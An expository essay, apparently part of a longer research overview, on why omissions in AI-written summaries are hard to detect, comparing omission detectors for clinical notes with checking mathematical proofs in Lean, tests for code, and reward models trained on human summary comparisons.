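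The researchers tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether they asked about completeness as well as faithfulness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, they measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would get 0.5. The eight designs got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with two of the designs, got 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions.

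In this test, the best of the eight designs scored only 0.68 even when the missing fact was critical. Some of the missing facts didn't belong in the note, and a judge might reasonably ignore the loss of a trivial one, but this explains only a little of the result.

In practice a judge sees one note, without an intact version to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, which amounts to no detection. A yes-or-no judge that asked whether anything important was missing flagged 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the intact ones, so the question mostly led it to flag more notes of both kinds.

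The company's own judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but explicitly telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Letting the judge reason at length raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its detection of false content also improved, so the difference between the two remained.

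### List the facts, then look for each

The remedy that worked best replaces the open question with many closed ones. One model call lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second call removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. If any critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and names the fact.

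Fox and colleagues also found, by accident, a version that needed fewer resources. They had a program rewrite a judge's instructions, and the new instructions were to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. This did little until the researchers gave the judge room to reason, and then it became the better detector.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
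| Best scoring judge, open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The two remedies caught 40% and 59% of omitted critical facts, up from almost none. A checker who relied on either would still miss many omissions.

A list of facts helps a judge much more when it checks each fact separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on the paired test rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Judging each fact separately raised the result to 0.79. The judge with the list seems to have made the same mistake as the human annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study, who passed summaries that were mostly right. When there are about 38 facts, one missing fact hardly changes an overall impression. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with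 an omission covered 92.9%. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of intact notes, average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, whereas the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

The test may favour the list-based system, because the researchers also built their notes by listing facts from the transcript. They gave a physician ten notes on which that system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the list-based system on all ten, but was also an author, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

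Both remedies missed most notes in which a fact was absent from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the first remedy flagged none and the second flagged four. It is debatable whether this counts as failure, since the information is still in the note. But in nine cases out of ten it was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

Omissions were harder to detect in real notes. Among 261 notes from three commercial products, the one-prompt version flagged 85% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those in which an earlier review had found none. A stricter threshold lowered these rates to 32% and 5%. Some of the false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed, so the true false-alarm rate is probably somewhat lower.

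### Agreeing on what matters

The rule works only if the system can identify which facts are critical. When Fox and colleagues extended it to supporting facts, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the intact notes, because good notes routinely leave those facts out.

Models didn't agree on importance without help. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

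where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Two models that graded details by their own lights reached 0.18. With a written rubric, the figure was 0.66. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of details, these correspond to actual agreement on about 51% and 80%.

The rubric may not explain all of the difference in agreement, because the graders and the number of details also changed. The lower figure comes from two successive models of one family grading 171 details, and the higher one from models of different families grading 683. Graders who share a rubric also agree partly because they are applying its author's judgment. The author decided once, for all consultations, what a clinician needs to know, but different readers can need different rubrics, as a councillor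 and a driver would when reading about the same bridge.

The system reported ten missing facts that it had graded critical. The physician at first agreed that one was critical, but after reading the system's reasons, accepted six and put the other four one grade lower. All ten therefore belonged in the note, but a system that reports only critical omissions would have reported one of them under the physician's first grades and six under the revised grades.

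### Borrowing past decisions

Two detectors for missing content were published in November 2026. One is designed to learn which content matters, while the other relies on someone already knowing this.

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to find what AI-written summaries of hospital stays leave out. Doctors have written such summaries for decades, and each one shows what its author thought worth including. The researchers took 5,000 admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes and had a model mark which sentences the doctor's summary reflected. They then trained a small model to predict those marks from the notes alone. For a new patient, the small model ranks all the sentences in the notes, a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100, and the system reports any that are missing.

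This took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, about a sixth of the price of asking a language model to rate every sentence. Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked reported omissions for each of 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 as real, compared with 3.3 for the more expensive system. Neither clinician accepted the rest of the cheaper method's reports, a little under half.

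A detector trained on doctors' summaries also learns their mistakes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of their two collections, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. If doctors regularly forget to record something, a model trained to predict what they record will rank it low and won't flag it as missing.

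The shortlist is also too short to confirm that a summary is complete. Admissions in the test set averaged about 600 sentences, and 37% of these, or some 220, were labeled as reflected in the doctor's summary. A list of 100 holds fewer than half of them. The actual coverage is better than this suggests, because many of the sentences repeat each other, with a lot of text in hospital notes copied from day to day.

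COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary contains a given fact by changing that fact in the source and leaving the summary unchanged. Suppose the bridge report says that the engineer dissented, and we change it to say that he agreed. A language model given the altered report should then assign a much lower probability to a summary that mentions the dissent, but about the same probability as before to one that never mentions the engineer.

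For a summary $S$ of $T$ tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and a source $X$, the model's average log-probability per token is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The method computes $\ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$, where $X'$ is the altered source. A small difference suggests that the summary omits the fact. The researchers averaged over up to three replacements so that the result would depend less on any one of them.

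The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a fact and the other left it out or made it vague, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters". With four open models, the method had AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best method that only compared the fact with the summary's text got 0.64. Altering the wrong fact in the source lowered the AUROC to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the method was responding to the right part of the source.

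It also responded to wording, though. When the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. The sources were also excerpts of at most 3,500 characters, about a page and a half.

The larger difficulty in using this method to find unknown omissions is that the user has to choose which fact to test. To test everything in the 400-paragraph bridge report, assuming one fact per paragraph and three replacements per fact, the model would have to score the summary against 1,201 versions of the report. This would produce a list of several hundred facts missing from the summary, nearly all of which no three-sentence summary should mention.

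### Do people miss omissions too?

People are worse at using the absence of a feature than its presence. *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (Newman, Wolff and Hearst, 1980) describes experiments in which people had to work out what distinguished correct displays from incorrect ones. They learned far more easily when the correct display had an extra symbol than when it lacked one.

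In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) describe an experiment closer to checking a summary. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three of the main branches, including the ignition. If they had noticed the omission, they should have raised "all other problems" to about 47%, but they put it at 14%. Experienced mechanics were also too easily satisfied with an incomplete diagram, so knowing about cars wasn't enough for them to notice what was missing.

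However, Fox and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be specific to machine judges. They cite Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages that came with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

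According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts went out unedited.

The study could easily have missed a difference between how often people catch omissions and how often they catch inaccuracies. When 5 of 20 people catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 47%. Only four drafts contained errors, divided between the two kinds, so a single unusually easy omission or unusually subtle inaccuracy could have hidden the difference. And if many of the physicians sent drafts after a quick glance, they would have missed errors of both kinds, even if one kind is much harder to catch when reading carefully.

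According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers checked whether physicians' edits removed the error before they sent the response. A physician who noticed the error but decided to let it pass would therefore count as having missed it.

Doctors might also do relatively well with omissions in this setting because their training has taught them what a reply should contain. A physician who reads a message about a painful, swollen calf already knows that the reply should mention the possibility of a blood clot, and will notice its absence almost as easily as a wrong dose. Someone checking a summary of a bridge inquiry they haven't read about doesn't know what it should include. So even if the result is right, it suggests that omissions stop being hard to notice once the checker knows what to expect, which largely agrees with the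 premise.

Other studies of people don't establish whether omissions are harder to catch than false claims. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50% of omissions. In another, radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, with an average of 62%, but a sentence that lacks a word often reads oddly, which gives the reader something to notice. A proper test would give people a long source and a summary with equal numbers of planted false claims and omissions, matched for importance. Based on the mechanics and their diagram, people would probably do worse on the omissions, but we don't know how much worse.

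### Is the list a second summary?

If the best way to find omissions is to list what the summary should contain, the checker may be writing another summary. Prices from the study of clinical notes give a rough idea of how much of the checking goes into that list. The version with separate calls costs 45 cents per note. Grading the facts by importance takes 71% of that and extracting them takes 19%, so about 90% of the money is spent deciding what the note should contain, before anyone has looked at it. The rest is spent looking for those facts in the note.

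A single call that reads the transcript and the note and gives a verdict costs less than half a cent. Writing a note can't cost vastly more, because it takes one reading of the transcript and perhaps a page of output. The full list-and-check procedure therefore almost certainly costs many times as much as writing the note. The one-prompt version is cheaper, at 4.6 cents, but probably still more expensive than writing.

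The list differs from a summary because it doesn't have to read well or be short. Whoever writes it can include the dissent, the cost and the bus detour without choosing between them. But the checker still has to decide which of the missing items matter. The system that reported every missing supporting fact, without separating out the ones that mattered, objected to a third of the good notes.

The checker can share one list between summaries. When the same list was used for several notes on one consultation, the price of the separate-call version fell from 45 cents to 14. As with a shared reading, the saving comes from doing the work once, in this case the work of selecting what matters. A list can also be used for different sources of the same type. Any discharge summary should mention allergies and changes to medication, and any summary of a public inquiry should state whether anyone dissented.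 Someone can write these requirements down once, and OmitEHR in effect does the same with thousands of decisions that doctors had already made for other reasons.

Someone checking the summary against a standard list would notice the missing engineer, but not the omission of something peculiar to this report, such as the laboratory's withdrawal of its load test, because nobody writing a list for inquiries in general would have thought to include it. To notice that omission, someone has to read the report and decide that the withdrawal matters.

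Even when making the list takes as much work as writing a summary, it can be worthwhile because it provides a second opinion. A person who reads the draft first may let it shape how they read the report, much as the people with the pruned diagram accepted the causes they were shown. This is why Fox and colleagues' system extracts the facts without seeing the note. If the same model writes both the note and the list, however, it may leave the same things out of both.

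The quickest version takes the councillor a minute. Before she opens the summary, she writes down five things she wants to know, including whether all the engineers agreed. She doesn't need the report for this. If the summary contains nothing about disagreement, she knows what to ask, but she or someone she trusts still has to check the 400 paragraphs to find out whether there was any.

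## Why mathematics and code are easier to check

A careful check of the bridge summary takes hours, but anyone can check the answers to some mathematical problems in minutes, even if nobody could solve those problems by hand in a lifetime. Part of this contrast comes from the difficulty of producing the work rather than checking it, since answers to such problems are very hard to find and summaries are fairly easy to write.

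### A formula with 30 switches

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of a list of on-off switches, called variables, meets every one of a set of conditions. Each condition, called a clause, gives a position for each of three switches and holds if at least one switch is in its given position. For example, the clause "switch 4 on, switch 17 off or switch 22 on" fails only if 4 is off, 17 is on and 22 is off.

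Thirty switches have $2^{30}$ settings, or about a billion. Suppose the formula has 120 random clauses. A setting has a 7 in 8 chance of meeting any one clause, so the average number of settings that meet all 120 is

$$2^{30} \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{120} \approx 118,$$

or about one in nine million. A person who is given one of these settings and spends a second on each clause can check it in two minutes. Someone who tried every setting by hand could drop each wrong one at the first clause it failed, after about eight clauses on average, and would still need about 270 years to get through them all.

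A computer could do this in seconds, but every extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 100 switches and 400 clauses, a computer testing a billion settings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one setting by hand would take less than seven minutes.

Good solvers don't try every setting, and theorists have long asked how much a clever method can save. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999, was a guess at the limit. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains the hypothesis. It holds that there is some fixed $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of switches. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Apart from a minor factor, the new algorithm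 takes time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The fraction that multiplies $n$ shrinks towards zero, so for every $c$, the algorithm beats $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we ignore constants and use logarithms to base 2, it is about 1 for 30 switches, which saves nothing, and it doesn't fall to a half until the number of switches has 78 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use.

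No one knows whether some algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps. This is the P versus NP question. If such an algorithm exists, finding an answer is never vastly harder than checking it, for 3-SAT or any other problem in NP. With the best methods known today, finding an answer to a 3-SAT problem can take vastly more steps than checking one.

### Summaries take little search

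The person who checks the formula has to look at all 120 clauses, because the setting might fail any of them, just as someone checking the summary has to read all 400 paragraphs of the bridge report. Clauses are shorter than paragraphs, but the two minutes of checking seem so short because searching for an answer takes 270 years. Five hours of checking would seem short too if the bridge summary took ten years to write.

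Writing a summary doesn't take ten years, because someone who has understood a report can write a passable one with hardly any search. The people who summarized whole books for Wu and colleagues spent far longer reading than writing. There are 10.6 million ways to choose three of the report's 400 paragraphs to build a summary from, but the writer already knows which few paragraphs matter, and many of the combinations would do. She can also improve one sentence without spoiling the others, whereas moving one switch to fix a clause can break several other clauses.

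The gap in difficulty between writing a summary and checking it is small partly because writing one is easy. A harder writing task would widen it. If all the parties to an inquiry had to agree on a fifty-word summary, drafting it might take weeks, but anyone could count the words and ask the parties whether they agreed. Checking whether the summary was faithful would be no easier.

Finding a proof usually takes a lot of search. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's model generated 14 million tokens to find the core of the algorithm. That is more text than a hundred novels, whereas a model that has read a novel can summarize it in about a thousand tokens.

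### One line for infinitely many cases

Mathematics also has rules of inference, which can make a short proof cover far more than a reader could check case by case. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" is a statement about infinitely many pairs of numbers, but one line proves it:

$$(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1).$$

Every odd number has the form $2a + 1$, so whatever follows from that form is true of all odd numbers, and nobody has to check individual sums such as 3 + 5 or 7 + 11.

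The claim "The council was never warned" covers only 400 paragraphs, but it has no short proof. The paragraphs share no form that rules out a warning, and reading the other 399 doesn't establish what paragraph 212 says, so the only way to verify the claim is to read the whole report.

Facts in the world constrain each other to some extent. If the council was abolished in 2020, nobody can have warned it in 2021. But the report being summarized may mistakenly say that someone did, and a checker who assumed this was impossible and didn't look for it could pass a claim that the report contradicts.

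### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular program among mathematicians for checking such proofs. Its library contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and new proofs can build on any of them.

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by the fixed rules of Lean's logic, from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already accepted. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the author would write the numbers as $2a + 1$ and $2b + 1$ and show that their sum equals $2(a + b + 1)$. If the algebra were wrong, Lean would report an error. If the author split a proof into cases and forgot one, the missing case would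 remain an unproved goal, and Lean would not accept the theorem.

Someone writing a proof in Lean can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but a reader can still detect the gap. As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An ordinary finished proof uses at most three standard axioms.

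The kernel needs no insight into the subject, so it can check proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean community certified that the code proves the library's statement of the hypothesis, although nobody yet understood the argument.

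Checking proofs of this size still takes a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, so he borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But writing such proofs used to take far more work than checking them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. By 2026, AI could produce the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

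Lean can have bugs, and Buzzard mentions one that affected the soundness of its kernel. Lean's manual recommends using a tool that runs several independently written kernels to check proofs that might be misleading, including any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every kernel to pass.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive integers when $n$ is 3 or more. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false: $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

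A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* start from the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. A bad translation turns this into "if $p$ is prime and $p = 4$, then $p$ is odd." Lean accepts a proof of this, because no prime equals 4 and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The theorem has a suitable name and a valid proof, but we learn nothing about primes from it.

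OpenAI and Anthropic both provided Lean proofs of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. Either algorithm is fast enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean did not check the exact theorem in the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a person could compare it with the paper.

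Sometimes the difference is much larger. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

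Comparing a formal statement with a paper is much like checking whether a summary is faithful. Someone has to read both and decide whether they mean the same thing, and a proof checker can't do this for them. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether a program halts. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't follow the written proof it accompanies. Lean's check establishes the formal theorem either way, but it doesn't show that the written argument works.

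A person checking a Lean proof has to read only its statement, which can take two lines even when the proof runs to millions. Some statements take much more work to check. To understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system managed to prove it. Even so, 5,600 lines is a small fraction of the more than 250,000 lines of code that the statement's file draws on. To check a summary, a person has to compare it with the whole source.

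### Running the program

Programmers check most software with tests, not formal proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose a program is meant to report whether a year is a leap year. The tester enters 2023 and expects "no", then enters 2024 and expects "yes". She needs a calendar to find the right answers, but she doesn't have to read the code.

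Tests cover only the cases that someone chose. A program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year would pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099. It would fail on 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tester would find the error only by thinking to include a year like 1900, whereas a proof would cover every year.

Still, we learn something from running a program that we may not learn from looking at it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared two ways of picking the best program from many candidates. The task was to match a hidden sequence of four operations, such as adding 1 or doubling. The first method ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The second used a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 scored programs. The model looked only at a candidate's length and at which operations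 and neighbouring pairs of operations it contained.

With 2,048 candidates, the programs picked by running them got 83% of the outputs right on average. Those picked by the statistical model got 10% right, barely better than the 8% for a candidate chosen at random. The model had done better with 512 candidates, because the larger pool contained more programs that had the features the model scored highly but gave wrong outputs. The model was deliberately crude, so we can infer little from the size of its failure about how well a good language model would judge. But the failure shows why developers want a check that nobody can pass on appearances alone. Reddy and Karmakar think such checks exist today only for formal proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules.

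A summary can't be run the way code can, so a checker has only the summary and its source to work with. A false summary can read just as well as a faithful one.

### Preparing the check in advance

Code is not always easy to check, even in Wei's account. He says that checking someone else's code can take as long as writing the program yourself, as with some data-processing programs. Another of his examples is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as long as working it out. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

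Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand takes one pass through 900 columns, and so does checking the result. Multiplying them takes 810,000 products of single digits, but a trick called casting out nines checks the answer with far less work. It adds up the digits of all three numbers, about 3,600 in total, and compares remainders after division by 9, missing about one random error in nine. For the sum, the same trick would mean adding about 2,700 digits, which is more work than doing the sum again. A summary is closer to the sum, since writing it and checking it each take one pass through the source.

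Wei suggests that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key for a mathematics competition lets people check a final answer in a moment, and enough good tests for a programming problem let anyone check a new solution quickly without reading it.

The nearest equivalent for a summary is a list of questions with answers from the source, such as when inspectors found the cracks, whether anyone warned the council, and whether all the engineers agreed. A person or a model tries to answer the questions from the summary alone, then compares those answers with the ones from the source. Twenty questions might take ten minutes, and a question that can't be answered from the summary points to an omission.

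Like the lists of facts for clinical notes, the key can only be prepared by reading the whole source, so it saves time only if it is used to check many summaries. Checking is often easier for programmers because they can recognize a correct result without producing it. A tester can check a program that sorts a million names without sorting them herself, by confirming that each name comes after the one before it and that no name is missing or new.

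The key also misses some false claims. If the summary invented a visit by the mayor, all twenty answers could still be correct. Wei gives a similar example, the task "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players settles most answers immediately, but someone still has to look up an unfamiliar name. Likewise, the checker would have to look for the mayor's visit in the report. If she instead rejected every claim that isn't in the key, she would reject faithful claims too. She also can't safely leave the preparation to a model, since Chen and colleagues found that models write faulty test suites.

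According to Wei, AI learns a task most easily when people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely follows real quality, and answers are easy to rank. With a prepared key, summaries are fairly quick to check, even in large numbers. Agreement is harder, because a driver and a councillor would want different questions in the key. The score also follows quality only loosely, since the summary loses no points for inventing the mayor's visit.

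### Do models check proofs better than they write them?

Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check than formal ones because a reader has to judge each step. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He has since given up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusts that others have read them. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), he notes that few qualified referees are willing to check long, specialized proofs carefully. László Babai's proof of a fast method for comparing networks stood for 14 months before another mathematician found a serious error.

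*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems. The researchers kept 200 solutions, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The marking took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, even though the experts had the official solutions.

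Each model then graded its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

The measure is a generous one, though. A model that marked every step correct without reading it would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two rates would be equal. To come out ahead, it only has to catch more errors than it raises false alarms. Overall, 58% of the steps were correct. A judge that caught only a fifth of the errors, and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct steps, would agree with the experts on

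$$0.58 \times 0.95 + 0.42 \times 0.20 \approx 0.64$$

of the steps. It would seem to verify better than it solved, despite missing four errors in five.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer test, because a judge that passes every step scores only 50%. On the steps from all three models, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4 71%. The best models of 2025 could therefore recognize many errors in proofs, including kinds they made themselves. Weaker models passed nearly every step. Identifying the first wrong step was harder, with GPT-5 scoring 71% and Gemini 52%.

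One of the missed errors was in a solution that divided a problem into cases but left out a case in which a certain whole number was even. A smaller model accepted the step, but the experts caught the error. They could do this from the proof alone, because a whole number is either odd or even and a complete proof has to deal with both. By contrast, a checker can't deduce by logic that a summary of an inquiry has to mention the dissenting engineer.

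### When passing the tests isn't enough

Tests can also be wrong. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from software projects and runs tests on their fixes. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when, for example, a test requires the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. A strict answer key for summaries would similarly reject a faithful claim because it used different words.

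Even good tests don't check everything people want from code. A change can pass them all and still duplicate existing code or confuse the next programmer. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, therefore grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, its model Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%.

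To decide whether to merge a change, a maintainer normally has to read it and think about how it fits the rest of the project. This is much more like certifying a summary than running tests is. But she has some advantages over the councillor. She probably knows the project already, as the chair of the inquiry knows her own report, and she can use tests to catch many errors before she starts reading.

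The table compares these tasks. The entries describe typical cases, since a routine proof takes little search and a two-page report takes little reading.

| Task | Search needed to produce it | What the check covers | When a gap shows | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Often enormous | Every step, by machine | Always, as an unproved goal | Whether the statement is the intended one |
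| Informal proof | Often enormous | Every step, by a reader | When the reader follows the logic closely | Whether each step has enough justification |
| Tested code | Moderate to large | Chosen inputs, by machine | When a test needs the missing part | Whether the tests capture what people want |
| Code review | Moderate to large | The change and the code around it, by a reader | When the reviewer knows what the change should do | Whether the change is correct and fits the project |
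| Summary | Little, after reading the source | The summary and the whole source, by a reader | When the checker knows what belongs in it | Whether the claims are faithful and what matters to the reader |

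## Measured gaps between judging and writing summaries

If the four explanations are right, checking a long, freely worded summary well enough to certify it should take only a little less effort than writing one. Checking should save more effort when the source is short, when the checker only ranks summaries, or when somebody has already reported the flaw. Most experiments on summaries use these easier cases, because paying people to read whole books costs too much. The measurements should therefore show that checking saves effort, and on the whole they do.

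### Training a writer on people's choices

The best-known result in favour of checking comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts, mostly about relationships, that the posters had summarized in a sentence or two. The posts had at most 512 tokens, which is less than a page. Labelers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The researchers collected 64,832 of these choices.

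They used the choices to train a reward model, a judge that reads a post with a summary and gives the summary a score. If two summaries get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write summaries that got high scores, penalizing it for drifting too far from how it had written before.

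A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on people's choices between summaries, wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. People preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on choices about 65% of the time, even after correcting for their greater length. Labelers gave that model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters'.

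People's judgments taught a model to write better summaries than the human ones it started from. This is good evidence that judging can be useful where imitation falls short, but the labelers only ranked summaries, and the sources took just a minute or two to read. In one hard case, the source was a post by a woman who was nervous about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she never said. The other was accurate but missed the point of the post. The labelers had to rank one flawed summary above the other, and four of the seven chose the unfaithful one.

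The rankings were also noisy. On one set of pairs, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 85% on the easiest. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Training can tolerate this much noise because errors average out over tens of thousands of choices, but a councillor who gets a single wrong verdict on the bridge summary has no other verdicts to average it with.

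The experiment doesn't show that the labelers judged better than they could write, either. The posters wrote their summaries casually, while Stiennon and colleagues trained and paid their labelers, who might have written better ones. Human summaries can be easy to beat. For news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences to the highlights the editors had written. In 20 cases the researchers examined where the preference was strong, 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 added something the article didn't say.

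In a fairer test, labelers would have spent the thousands of hours that the comparisons took on writing summaries instead, and the researchers would have trained a model on those. They say this would have cost too much. At the pace Wu and colleagues estimated for reading and summarizing a short passage, labelers could have written about 18,000 careful summaries in 2,000 hours. It is still unknown whether training on those summaries would have produced a better model.

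### A judge that fails under pressure

The reward model was good at detecting some kinds of error. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased toward long summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

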